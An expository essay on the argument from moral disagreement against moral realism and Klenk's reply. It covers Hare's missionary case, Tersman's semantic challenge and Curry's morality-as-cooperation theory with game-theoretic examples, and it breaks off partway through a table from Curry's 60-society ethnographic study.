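# Morality as Cooperation, Concepts as Tools, and the Argument from Moral Disagreement

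## The argument from moral disagreement

People disagree about right and wrong, and many disagreements last however long they argue. The stock examples within modern societies are capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat. Historians and anthropologists have also described peoples who accepted killing infants or the old. Philosophers have long treated such disagreement as evidence about the nature of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

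Arguments of this type are collectively called "the argument from moral disagreement". They belong to metaethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. They usually target moral realism, roughly the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Klenk (2021), in *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, offered realists a new reply. It combines the hypotheses that moral language exists to help people cooperate and that many moral disputes are about how to use a word, which people pursue because the choice of word has practical effects. There are at least three arguments from disagreement, and how good the reply is depends on which one it has to answer.

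### What realists and their opponents hold

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, and that people can know some of these truths. Ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible, for example, but a realist can say that it was wrong then too, and that the Greeks who approved of it were mistaken, much as they could be mistaken about the size of the Sun. As Enoch (2008) points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, the thesis is only that there are some objective moral truths, so a realist can leave other values to local custom.

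Realism includes a claim about language called cognitivism, the view that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false. Suppose Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. For a cognitivist, they disagree about a single claim and can't both be right, just as if they disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. A cognitivist need not be a realist. The Australian philosopher John Mackie held that moral sentences express beliefs, but that every belief that credits something with a moral property is false, because there are no such properties.

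Non-cognitivism is the view that moral sentences express attitudes, plans or preferences rather than beliefs. Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* (2006), which contains the most elaborate recent version of the argument Klenk sets out to answer, gives "It is right to give to charity" as a sample sentence. On a non-cognitivist account, to accept this sentence is to be in favour of giving to charity, and there is no moral fact for it to report. Some non-cognitivists have thought of the attitude as an emotion, others as something closer to a command. Non-cognitivists can still make sense of the disagreement between Jane and Eric, because Jane wants nobody to eat meat, Eric wants to go on eating it, and they can't both get what they want.

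Many moral disagreements pose no problem for realism. Two people may differ over the death penalty only because one believes that it deters murderers and the other doesn't, and better statistics would settle the matter. Deep moral disagreement does pose a problem. Klenk defines it as moral disagreement that the parties cannot rationally resolve once each sets aside the grounds that led them to the disputed claim. Without that condition, each party could declare the other mistaken simply by repeating the argument in dispute. The death penalty disagreement would be deep if both people agreed about deterrence, cost and how often courts convict the innocent, but still disagreed about whether a state may kill a murderer. Each could then appeal only to reasoning that the other rejects.

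Real cases like this are hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposed by the philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich. They draw on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who explain why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North by a "culture of honor" that permits a harsh response even to a small insult. Many settlers of the South descended from herders, in Scotland for example, and a herder with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose cattle to thieves. Doris, Plakias and Stich tentatively argue that Northerners and Southerners might still disagree about such violence even if everyone had the facts and reasoned well. A realist can still suspect that one side has not thought its view through.

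### Disagreement as evidence about moral facts and moral knowledge

The best-known metaphysical argument about whether moral facts exist is Mackie's "argument from relativity" of 1977. Moral codes vary between societies and periods, and between classes and groups within a society. Mackie thought they vary because ways of life vary, whereas scientists disagree because they have to speculate on inadequate evidence. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously; they didn't adopt it because they perceived that it was right. He found this explanation much more credible than the alternative, that all societies perceive the same objective values but most perceive them very badly. If he was right, moral facts play no part in explaining moral beliefs, which removes one reason for believing in such facts. But habits could shape opinion in this way whether or not moral facts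 exist.

The epistemological argument challenges claims to moral knowledge, not the existence of moral facts. Sarah McGrath's 2008 version relies on the principle that a person's belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and the believer has no more reason to think the other person is in error than to think they themselves are. Suppose two people have read the same literature on capital punishment and reason equally well, but reach opposite conclusions, and each can see that the other is just as well placed to judge. By McGrath's principle, neither knows whether capital punishment is wrong, even if one of them is right. Realists hold that people can know some moral truths, so enough disagreement of this kind would count against their view. However, the argument applies only to beliefs that people seriously contest, and hardly anyone contests that pain is bad.

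### Hare's missionary and the cannibals

The semantic argument starts from a puzzle about words that the British philosopher Richard Hare posed in *The Language of Morals* (1952). In his dated example, a missionary arrives among cannibals and finds that they have a word that works just as "good" does in English, as their most general term of praise. But while the missionary calls gentle and compassionate people good, the cannibals reserve their word for the rash and aggressive, above all those who collect many scalps.

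If the word for "good" in each language simply stands for the features by which its speakers apply it, the missionary and the cannibals don't disagree about who is good. In the missionary's English the word means, among other things, "doing no murder", and in the cannibals' language it means, in Hare's phrase, "productive of maximum scalps". So the missionary speaks truly when he calls people who take no scalps good, and the cannibals speak truly when they apply their word to people who take many. They no more contradict each other than two people talking about a "bank" when one means the side of a river and the other means a lender.

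Hare thought this absurd, because the two sides plainly do disagree. Fisher (2007), in *Moral Disagreement*, a review of Tersman's book, lists the signs of disagreement: they feel opposed, they debate, and each tries to persuade the other. Hare therefore concluded that "good" must mean the same for both. Since they don't agree about what to call good, the shared meaning must lie in the word's use to praise. On this non-cognitivist account, they disagree because one side commends what the other condemns.

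### The semantic challenge, premise by premise

The semantic challenge generalises the story. It is the argument that realists cannot explain why people who apply a moral word by different rules still disagree and do not merely talk past each other. Tersman calls it the "argument from ambiguity". Klenk reconstructs it from four premises:

1. Cognitivism: moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false.
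2. Disagreement: there is moral disagreement, and the parties to it follow different rules when they apply the disputed word.
3. Charity: if cognitivism is true and the parties follow different rules when they apply the word, they mean different things by it.
4. Verbal dispute: if they mean different things by the word, they cannot be in disagreement.

These claims cannot all be true. According to the disagreement premise, there are people who follow different rules and disagree with each other. Given cognitivism, the charity premise implies that these people mean different things because they follow different rules. The verbal-dispute premise then implies that they do not disagree.

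The charity premise is the least obvious of the four. It rests on a principle of interpretation, made prominent by Donald Davidson and David Lewis, that an interpreter should assign meanings to a speaker's words so that most, or at least many, of the speaker's statements come out true. A case from Elliott and Isserow's 2024 paper *Moral Kombat* illustrates it. Kano, a visitor from another world, seems to be telling Sonya that there is nothing wrong with torturing puppies for fun. Sonya is horrified until she discovers that "torture" in Kano's language means what "play with" means in hers. Elliott and Isserow stipulate this translation, but we can easily imagine how Sonya might arrive at it. Suppose Kano also remarks that children torture puppies in the park every afternoon and that the puppies wag their tails throughout. "Play with" is the better translation because it makes almost everything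 Kano says true, whereas taking the word to mean "torture" makes almost all of it false.

The same reasoning applies to the cannibals. If cognitivism is true, their word for "good" stands for some property. They are nearly always wrong about what is good if that property is the one the missionary has in mind, but nearly always right if it is fierceness and success in taking scalps. The principle favours the second translation, so "good" means different things to the two sides. This conclusion depends on cognitivism. For a non-cognitivist, the meaning of "good" lies in the attitude it expresses, so someone can call very strange things good and still mean the same thing by the word as everyone else.

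A realist who wants to keep cognitivism must therefore reject one of three premises. Rejecting the disagreement premise means saying that the missionary and the cannibals only seem to disagree. Tersman reports in *The Argument from Ambiguity*, the chapter of his book on the challenge, that some writers with realist sympathies have said this about moral disputes. Their opponents find it incredible, because the disputes look in every way like genuine conflicts.

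More realists have attacked the charity premise. On Richard Boyd's theory, a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, and a property can do that even among people who make serious mistakes about it. The missionary and the cannibals could then be talking about the same property, even if one side is badly wrong about what has it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment about an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their conduct much as people on Earth do. In the thought experiment, the property that regulates "right" is the maximising of happiness on Earth and conformity to certain duties on the twin planet. Boyd's theory implies that the two peoples are talking about different things, which brings back Hare's puzzle, because an argument between an Earthling and a Twin Earthling about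 whether some act was right would look exactly like a moral disagreement.

Tersman similarly concludes that when people decide whether they face a real opponent, they don't ask which property regulates the opponent's vocabulary. He also rejects Ralph Wedgwood's theory that a moral word gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, because it requires giving up the idea that moral beliefs get their content in the same way as beliefs in physics. Fisher reasonably asks why a realist should mind giving that up. The charity premise is not secure, but Klenk grants it for the sake of argument so that his reply will work even if the premise is true.

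A realist might reject the remaining premise, the verbal-dispute premise, by saying that the missionary and the cannibals mean different things and hold compatible beliefs, but still disagree because the missionary is against scalping and the cannibals are for it. Realism allows this, and people who believe that something is wrong usually dislike it as well. The further step in the challenge is that the realist has now explained the disagreement entirely by a clash of attitudes, which is the non-cognitivist's explanation. In Tersman's terms, the realist has appealed to something external to realism.

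Set the two accounts side by side. The cognitivist has two meanings and two compatible beliefs, and has to add a clash of attitudes to get any disagreement out of them. The non-cognitivist needs one meaning, and the clash of attitudes is simply what the two sides express when they use the word. In the cognitivist's account the beliefs contribute nothing to explaining why the parties are at odds. Non-cognitivism therefore comes out as the better explanation, and realism, which needs cognitivism, is weaker for it. (Klenk also rejects the verbal-dispute premise, but he looks for the disagreement in how the parties want to use the word.)

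### How much the challenge proves

The semantic challenge would weaken an argument for realism rather than refute realism. Moral disagreement was originally a point in realists' favour. An argument about abortion feels like an argument about a fact, and realists can easily explain why, since on their view the two sides hold beliefs that cannot both be true. Some of their rivals have no explanation this simple. A crude subjectivist is also a cognitivist, but one who thinks that "eating meat is wrong" merely reports the speaker's own disapproval, and so must say that Jane and Eric are each describing their own feelings and may both be right. If the semantic challenge works, realists have the same problem in cases like Hare's, where the parties show every sign of disagreement but their beliefs are compatible.

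Tersman concludes that cognitivists who fall back on clashing attitudes have "little reason for remaining cognitivists". Fisher quotes this passage and takes the argument to show that we should reject realism. Klenk and Enoch read the argument more modestly, as removing one source of support, and Klenk adds that there may be other reasons to accept cognitivism. The modest reading suits the argument better, because an inference to the best explanation of one phenomenon can't show that a theory is false when other evidence may support it.

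Enoch doubts that disagreement achieves even this much, and concludes that arguments from moral disagreement itself have "almost no weight" against realism. To meet the semantic challenge, anyone who believes in objective moral facts must explain how the word "wrong" comes to refer to wrongness and not to some other property, or to nothing at all. But they would have to explain this even if everyone agreed about every moral question. Enoch makes the same point about knowledge. It would be just as puzzling how human beliefs could match objective moral facts in a world without moral disputes. He also asks why a realist shouldn't accept that "wrong" means different things in two languages, since what is objectively wrong stays wrong and the other language may just lack a good word for it.

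But Enoch makes a large concession, that disagreement limits which theories of meaning a realist can accept. If a theory implies that two communities are talking past each other when they plainly aren't, the theory is mistaken. Hare's story relies mainly on this point. Disagreement may not threaten the existence of moral facts, but it rules out some otherwise natural accounts of how people manage to talk about them. Enoch thinks Wedgwood's account may survive Tersman's criticism, but he does not develop his own.

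### Disagreement without shared meanings

Elliott and Isserow try to meet the challenge by rejecting the verbal-dispute premise without borrowing anything from non-cognitivism. They defend analytic naturalism, a form of realism on which a moral word picks out whatever best fits the word's role in a community's shared moral outlook. If two communities' outlooks differ enough, their moral words differ in meaning. Elliott and Isserow therefore accept that Sonya and Kano, who come from worlds with different moralities, may mean different things by "obligatory", and that both may be speaking the truth when Sonya says "Giving to charity is obligatory" and Kano says that it is not. But they deny that this makes their dispute merely verbal. On their usage, a disagreement is a conflict between two people's beliefs, while a dispute is an exchange of words, which can express the disagreement clumsily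 or indirectly.

In one of their nonmoral cases, Sonya and Kano are due to fight a match that will start when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds to the east and says that the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. The two statements are compatible, since both are true if more rain is coming from the west. But Sonya still disagrees with Kano, because given what they both know about wind and clouds, her remark implies that the match won't begin soon.

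Differences of meaning need not prevent disagreement either. In another case, Kano says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". Sonya slightly misunderstands him, but they still disagree, because he thinks it is fine to torture anything that can speak, which includes many conscious beings, and she thinks it is not.

The argument about giving to charity works in a similar way, according to Elliott and Isserow. Sonya's "obligatory" and Kano's "obligatory" differ in meaning but have much the same function, since people in both worlds treat obligations as especially weighty reasons for action. So Sonya will believe that there are usually weighty reasons to give, apart from self-interest, and Kano will deny this. This is the conflict of belief that a cognitivist was looking for.

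The reply works if Sonya and Kano share the notion of a reason. But a critic can raise the puzzle again by supposing that "reason" also means different things in the two worlds. Elliott and Isserow answer that the words in the two outlooks would still be tied to conduct and psychology in similar ways but applied to different acts, so the outlooks would probably imply incompatible things about the world outside ethics. That is harder to accept where the parties already agree about everything outside ethics, as in the second version of the death-penalty example. It is also unclear how far the reply helps with the cannibals, who have less in common with the missionary than Kano has with Sonya. Hare gave the two sides a shared word of praise, but it would take further argument to show that people who praise with the same word must also share enough beliefs about reasons to contradict each other.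 Elliott and Isserow present their answer as compatible with replies that appeal to attitudes and with replies, like Klenk's, on which the parties are arguing about how to use the word.

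## How problems of cooperation produce moral rules

If Klenk is right, the missionary and the cannibals may be arguing about how to use a word. People rarely argue fiercely about words unless something else depends on the outcome, and Klenk thinks that in moral disputes, cooperation often does. He relies on a theory called morality as cooperation, which holds that morality, including moral language, is a set of evolved and invented solutions to problems of cooperation. Oliver Scott Curry, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has developed the theory in the most detail.

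The theory explains a moral rule in three steps. First, people repeatedly face a situation where they could all gain by cooperating. Second, a strategy that secures the gain spreads, either because people with an instinct for it leave more descendants or because someone invents it and others copy it. Third, people approve of those who follow the strategy, condemn those who don't, and call the strategy good. Curry's *Morality as cooperation* (2016) gives the example of borrowing £10 from a wealthy friend who then forgets about the loan. Most people feel some pull to repay it. According to the theory, they feel this pull because everyone gains from lending and borrowing over the years, and nobody would lend if borrowers kept the money. The approval of repayment then extends even to cases where the lender would never notice the missing money.

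### Games in which everyone can gain

Curry takes his problems of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Game theorists call any such situation a game, however serious. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player's gain is another's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' total payoff can grow or shrink, so everyone may gain or lose together. Two people are in such a game when a tree that neither can lift alone blocks their road. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) use "cooperation" to cover interactions that can have more than one winner.

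People who could all gain by cooperating won't necessarily do so. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. A rule of conduct that isn't an equilibrium tends to break down, because somebody does better by breaking it. But an equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and people can be stuck in one for a long time.

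The players don't have to calculate. A strategy can be an inherited tendency, and its payoff can be the number of surviving offspring. Tendencies that do well then become more common over the generations. Game theory came into biology this way, and this approach lets Curry use the same mathematics for a bird defending its nest and a family dividing an inheritance.

Curry's doctoral thesis, *Morality as Natural History* (2005), distinguished four kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, coordinating, exchanging favours and settling conflicts. The later theory splits the last of these into four strategies, making seven kinds in all.

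| Recurring problem | Strategy | What people call good | What people call bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, and some need help more than others | Help relatives | Caring for one's family | Neglecting kin |
| People gain by acting together but must settle on one plan | Join in and follow the group's plan | Loyalty, friendship, keeping local conventions | Betraying one's group |
| Some people take favours and give none | Cooperate on condition that others do | Trust, gratitude, returning favours, revenge | Free-riding |
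| A fight would hurt both rivals | Display strength | Bravery and fortitude | Cowardice |
| A fight would hurt both rivals | Give way to the stronger | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect |
| Rivals want something that they could divide | Divide it | Fairness and compromise | Unfairness |
| Rivals want something that one of them already has | Leave it with the holder | Respect for property | Theft |

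Curry and colleagues expect game theorists to add more kinds of cooperation to the list, and for each one the theory would predict another moral value. They used descriptions of 60 societies to test the prediction that people everywhere approve of the seven already listed.

### Helping relatives

Suppose a gene makes animals share food with their relatives. The sharer loses something, so it is not obvious why the gene doesn't die out. The biologist William Hamilton answered this in 1964 by pointing out that a relative may carry a copy of the same gene. The gene spreads if

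r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene. One can count both the cost and the benefit in offspring. The chance is one half for a parent, a child or a full sibling, one quarter for a grandchild, a niece or an uncle, and one eighth for a first cousin.

Suppose an animal that gives up a meal has one fewer offspring, and the relative who eats the meal raises three more. If the relative is a sister, r × B is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so a gene for making this sacrifice spreads. For a niece r × B is 0.75, and for a cousin it is 0.375, so a gene for making the same sacrifice for either of them would become rarer. It would spread only if the meal let the niece raise more than four extra offspring, or the cousin more than eight.

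The benefit can exceed the cost only when the two animals are in different situations. If a hungry animal fed an equally hungry sister, the sister would gain only as much as the feeder lost. Curry's main example of a lasting difference is age. An old animal loses little by going without food because it will have few more offspring, while its young gain more from the food because most of their breeding is ahead of them. This is why parental care is the most familiar result of Hamilton's rule.

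A mother feeds her child because she loves it, without first calculating r × B. According to the theory, people approve of such love, and of the family duties that go with it, because of the evolutionary history that this calculation describes. Of the seven problems, this one fits the idea of a common gain least well, because the helper ends up with fewer offspring of its own and only the copies of the gene clearly benefit.

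### Settling on one plan

Two neighbours own a net that takes two people to handle. They can fish at the river or the lake, and the fishing is equally good at both. Each takes home one basket of fish if they turn up at the same place, and nothing if they turn up at different places.

The game has two equally good equilibria. If both go to the river, neither gains by switching to the lake alone, and the same holds if both go to the lake. Their interests don't conflict at all, but they can still fail, because neither place is the obvious one to choose. If each tosses a coin they will meet only half the time, for an average of half a basket. (Tossing coins is an equilibrium too, since neither can improve on it alone, but it is a poor one.)

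Consider a village where people pair up at random and each goes to either the river or the lake. If 60 per cent go to the river, a person who goes there finds a partner 60 per cent of the time, and a person who goes to the lake only 40 per cent of the time. People therefore do better by switching to the river, and the advantage grows as more of them switch, until everyone goes there. In another village, a small initial majority for the lake would lead everyone to the lake instead. Each custom is stable once everyone follows it, and neither is more correct than the other.

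Curry and colleagues list several ways in which people and other animals settle such problems, including tradition, leadership, signals and badges of membership. They expect people to approve of those who adopt local conventions, join in collective projects and side with their own group. In the village, a convention that began by accident can still acquire moral force, because a villager who wanders off to the lake leaves a partner at the river with a useless net.

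### Returning favours

Unlike the fishing partners, each player in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the subject, can gain by letting the other down. For example, two farmers may need help at different times in the harvest. If both help, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither helps, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 5.

If they will never meet again, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Refusing gets 5 instead of 3 if the other helps, and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses. So the only equilibrium is for both to refuse and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had helped.

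The result changes if the farmers may meet again. Suppose each follows the strategy "cooperate until the other defects", so that he helps at first, keeps helping as long as the other does, and refuses forever after the other refuses once. Let w be the chance, after any harvest, that there will be another. The expected number of further harvests is w / (1 − w), which is 1 if w is one half and 9 if w is nine tenths.

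A farmer who defects gets 5 instead of 3 this year, a gain of 2. In every later year the neighbour refuses to help, so the defector gets at most 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Defecting is therefore better only if the farmer expects fewer than one further harvest, which requires w, the chance of another round, to be below one half. At exactly one half, cooperating throughout yields an expected total of 6, and defecting yields the same (5 + 1). At nine tenths, cooperating yields 30 and defecting only 14. Delaying the defection does not help, because the same comparison comes up every year. With these payoffs, the strategy is stable whenever w is at least one half.

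Cooperation is stable here but not inevitable. Two farmers who always refuse to help are also in equilibrium, because the first to offer help would get 0 instead of 1 and no help in return. The calculation therefore shows how cooperation can last once it exists, but not how it began.

"Cooperate until the other defects" is also very harsh, as one lapse ends cooperation for good. Curry and colleagues mention a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. Because it resumes cooperating once the other player does, it is easier to exploit. Someone can defect every second round and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With the same payoffs, tit-for-tat is stable only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, so this kind of forgiveness is easier to sustain among people who expect to go on dealing with each other.

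Curry and colleagues connect this kind of cooperation with a range of moral feelings. People approve of gratitude, trust and making amends, but also of revenge, since the threat of retaliation makes cheating unprofitable. Many readers would hesitate to call revenge good, but the theory describes what people approve of, and a philosopher may not approve of the same things.

### Settling disputes without a fight

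The other four strategies concern rivals who want the same food, territory or mate. A fight can harm both sides more than the prize would benefit them, so the contest is not zero-sum, and the rivals share an interest in settling it another way. Curry therefore counts avoiding a damaging fight as cooperation.

Rivals can avoid a fight if each reliably displays how well it would fight and the weaker backs down. The stronger then gets the prize and the weaker escapes injury. Repeated contests of this kind often produce a ranking that saves rivals the trouble of competing each time. In humans, Curry traces the "heroic virtues" of bravery, fortitude, skill and wit to the display of strength, and the "monkish virtues" of humility, deference and obedience to giving way. Generosity can also be a display, since a chief who gives away half his cattle shows that he can afford to.

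When the prize can be split, the rivals can bargain. Familiar rules for dividing it include "I cut, you choose", meeting in the middle and taking turns. In the models that Curry and colleagues cite, rivals get shares according to their bargaining power, so equally powerful rivals get equal shares. A stronger rival gets more, so the models do not by themselves explain why anyone thinks the weak deserve as much as the strong.

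The last strategy is to leave a thing with whoever already has it. Territorial animals often do this, and human versions include queues and property law. It favours whoever came first, but latecomers also benefit because they avoid a fight.

### When people condemn cooperation

People don't admire bank robbers for trusting each other, taking risks together and sharing the money, even though the robbers are cooperating. Curry and colleagues explain this, along with moral dilemmas, by proposing that a cooperative act will seem bad only when it defeats some larger form of cooperation, and an uncooperative act will seem good only when it serves one. The robbers' loyalty to each other damages a wider system of property and exchange. An employee who reports a crime against her boss's orders isn't deferring to him, but people may praise her because she protects a larger form of cooperation. Curry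 and colleagues say that the underlying question in every case is whether the behaviour promotes cooperation.

They don't say how to measure which cooperation is larger. In another of Curry's everyday cases, a person is about to join the defence of a country under attack when their mother rings to say she is seriously ill. Defending the country involves far more people, but one more recruit may make hardly any difference to the war, while the mother may have nobody else. Which cooperation is larger depends on whether one counts the people involved, the total benefit or the difference this one person makes, so two people could accept the criterion, agree about all the facts and still give opposite advice.

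The claim is also hard to test without such a measure. If researchers decided which form of cooperation was larger by which one people approved of, they could never find a counterexample. They would need to estimate the gains independently and then ask people which form they approved of. The bank robbery is an easy case because almost any measure would give the same result.

### Why moral codes differ

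Societies face the same problems of cooperation, but some problems are more common or more serious in one place than in another. Curry and colleagues therefore predict that societies share the seven moral values but rank them differently. Family duty and deference should matter most where people deal mainly with relatives and superiors, while honest exchange and fairness should matter more where they deal with mobile strangers of equal status. From their reading, the researchers had the impression that some societies put family before group and others group before family, and that some gave precedence to an overwhelming duty of revenge while others subordinated it to group solidarity. They could not test the prediction because they had recorded only whether each value was present or absent. They suggest comparing moral values with measures such as family size, mobility, reliance on trade,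 inequality and how often a society goes to war.

The farmers' game shows how a difference in circumstances could have this effect. Villagers who will almost certainly meet again can rely on each other's interest in future dealings. For travellers who meet once on the road, w is well below one half, so they need some other safeguard, such as a court or a reputation that travels with them. The "culture of honor" that herders may have brought to the American South also fits this pattern, since a reputation for violent revenge is worth more to a herder than to a wheat farmer.

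Conventions are another source of difference, as with the river and the lake. Both villages value following local custom, which leads them to do different things because their customs differ.

This account rivals Mackie's explanation of why moral codes vary, which took ways of life as given. Curry offers a reason why some ways of life become customary and attract approval, and it implies a good deal of agreement underneath the variation. But his account is better suited to differences between societies than to a disagreement about abortion between next-door neighbours, who face much the same problems. A defender could reply that some neighbours, such as a soldier and a shopkeeper, face different problems, or that the neighbours disagree about which rule would work. Klenk takes up the second suggestion.

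### What moral language is for

Curry's theory is mainly about behaviour and the approval of it, but Klenk needs a claim about words. He takes one from a 2016 article by the philosopher Max Barkhausen. According to Barkhausen, a major function of moral language, and of the mental capacities needed to use it, is to coordinate people on "mutually beneficial rules of conduct" where they can all gain.

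In the fishing game, one neighbour can solve the problem by calling "river" over the fence in the morning. The farmers need words too, because "Cooperate until the other defects" works only if they agree about what counts as defecting. Suppose one farmer sends her teenage son to help in her place and thinks she has kept the bargain, while her neighbour thinks she has broken it. He refuses to help the next year, she takes his refusal as an unprovoked betrayal, and they become enemies, though each followed the rule as they understood it. If they had shared an understanding of the word "cheating", both would have known in advance whether sending the son counted as cheating. The rest of the village would also have known whom to blame, which matters if people choose their partners by reputation.

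So people have a practical reason to argue about how to apply a moral word, since this can affect who helps whom and who gets punished. Barkhausen's claim suggests why arguing about the word would be worthwhile, but it doesn't by itself show that people are doing so when they seem to be arguing about right and wrong.

It also leaves open whether moral sentences express beliefs, as Klenk's realist needs them to. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) distinguish signals that inform one person about something only another can see, as when a lookout calls that a storm is coming, from signals that only keep people in step, like the calls at a dance. The second kind doesn't have to match anything beyond the dancers. Sterelny and Fraser argue that moral thinking does both jobs. The more it evolved to track what helps or hinders cooperation, rather than merely to keep people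 in step, the more natural it is to treat moral sentences as true or false, and the less plausible non-cognitivism becomes. The word "coordinate" in Barkhausen's formula could cover either job, so a realist can't assume that the formula supports realism.

### What evolved and what people invented

Klenk states the hypothesis more strongly than Barkhausen. He says that the capacity for moral language and its use are an evolutionary adaptation for mutually beneficial cooperation, which means that natural selection produced them because they promoted such cooperation. Curry, less specifically, calls morality a collection of "instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions". In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom complains that they never say which parts are innate and which are learned.

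Bloom also objects to the third step of the theory, because the benefits of cooperation don't explain why people think of it as a duty. Most people like ice cream without thinking that anyone is obliged to eat it. Rats and dogs cooperate, and respond differently to partners who cooperate and partners who don't, but they presumably have no notion of right and wrong. So the need to cooperate can't be enough to produce morality, and something must have happened in human history that didn't happen to these animals.

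The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed how problems of cooperation might have led to moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes his account in three stages. First, early human ancestors, living in groups like those of chimpanzees, evolved a limited tendency to respond to the wishes of possible allies. Selfish impulses often overrode this tendency, so they had to spend much of their time making peace, for example by long sessions of grooming, which kept groups small. Next, they evolved what Kitcher calls normative guidance, the ability to judge how one ought to act and to be moved by that judgement, together with guilt and resentment. Individuals with this ability made more dependable allies, and groups could grow. Finally, people invented most of the rules through cultural evolution over thousands of years. Curry, by contrast,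 thinks that natural selection also shaped the content of many of them.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares apes with children, instead divides morality into sympathy and fairness in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). Sympathy is old, since practically all mammals show concern for their young, and helping out of pure sympathy involves no sense of obligation. Fairness is more complicated, and Tomasello connects it with collaboration between partners who need each other. His answer to Bloom would therefore begin with joint projects, in which each partner owes the other a share of the work and of the proceeds. On his view, the sense of owing something evolved, and cultures later built their particular norms on it. He would also object to Curry's list because it treats family care and fair division as instances of the same thing.

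Sterelny and Fraser doubt that what evolved can be cleanly separated from what people invented. As human groups became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question of work, property and family responsibility as it arose. They fell into default ways of doing things, came to expect others to keep to them, planned accordingly, and resented anyone who didn't. These expectations gradually became norms. People who were good at learning and keeping norms then did better, so culture affected which genes spread, and those genes in turn made more elaborate norms possible.

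Reputation gave each person another reason to be moral. People benefit from being chosen as partners, and a good reputation helps them to be chosen. The most reliable way to get a good reputation is to deserve it. Sterelny and Fraser conclude that people evolved to have real moral commitments, which they don't reconsider every time breaking one would benefit them. This would explain the forgotten £10 better than a theory that says people repay only to keep their credit.

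But Sterelny and Fraser think that cooperation is only part of the story. They describe morality as a mosaic in which some pieces distinguish one group from another, some are left over from religious ideas about purity, and some survive because they suit the rich and powerful. Even a norm that reduces cooperation can last once everyone expects it. Where custom forbids unrelated men and women to deal with each other, a man who ignores the custom seems strange and unpredictable, so he does better to comply, even though the custom leaves the whole community worse off. Sterelny and Fraser also make the philosophical claim that facts about cooperation make some moral claims true, but one can accept their history without accepting that claim.

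Some biologists and philosophers instead think that natural selection never favoured moral judgement as such. They think it is a by-product of general intelligence, because people who reflect on everything else will also reflect on how to treat each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls adaptation the more common view but treats the question as open. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about prominent claims by the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce that natural selection produced morality.

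Klenk's argument depends little on the claim about adaptation. Money is useful for trade even though it isn't a biological adaptation, and people could likewise use moral words to agree on rules even if those words were a late invention. His argument does require that people want the gains of cooperation and value the conduct that secures them, because otherwise they would have no common purpose in arguing about the words.

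## Whether cooperation is judged good everywhere

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people everywhere value the conduct that makes cooperation work. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue is condemned by some whole society. David Hume thought that people of all nations and ages had admired courage, friendship and fidelity. Curry and colleagues looked for an answer in ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They predicted that no society would condemn any of the seven kinds of cooperation, except where it interfered with some larger cooperation.

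### The 60-society study

The texts came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographic works. The archive has a standard random sample of 60 societies from six regions. For each society, it holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed there for more than a year. Spreading the sample around the world reduces what anthropologists call Galton's problem, which is that neighbouring societies may share a value only because one copied it from the other, so they don't provide separate evidence.

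Curry and colleagues gathered the paragraphs about these societies that the archive's indexers had filed under "ethics" or "norms", and searched for others by keyword. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs, about 600,000 words, from works published between 1704 and 2009. For each paragraph, a coder decided whether it contained evidence that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. For example, an ethnographer might report that people considered the behaviour a duty or its opposite shameful.

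Two of the researchers, Curry and Mullins, read everything and kept 1,426 paragraphs that bore on at least one of the seven values. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded those paragraphs separately. The researchers measured agreement between the two sets of codes with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The overall kappa was 0.58, which is moderate.

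The agreement score for fairness was only 0.14, which is poor. The two sides gave the same answer for 1,241 of the 1,426 paragraphs, but nearly always because neither saw any mention of fairness. At least one side saw fairness in 207 paragraphs, and they agreed on just 22 of these. The third coder had counted praise for sharing in general, whereas Curry and Mullins wanted cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute.

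The coders discussed their differences until they agreed. Their final set had 962 moral judgments in 761 paragraphs, and 961 of the judgments favoured cooperation.

| Value | Judgments in favour | Judgments against | Share of societies with a judgment in favour | Agreement before discussion (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Helping relatives | 214 | 0 | 78% | 0.52 |
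| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 72% | 0.66 |
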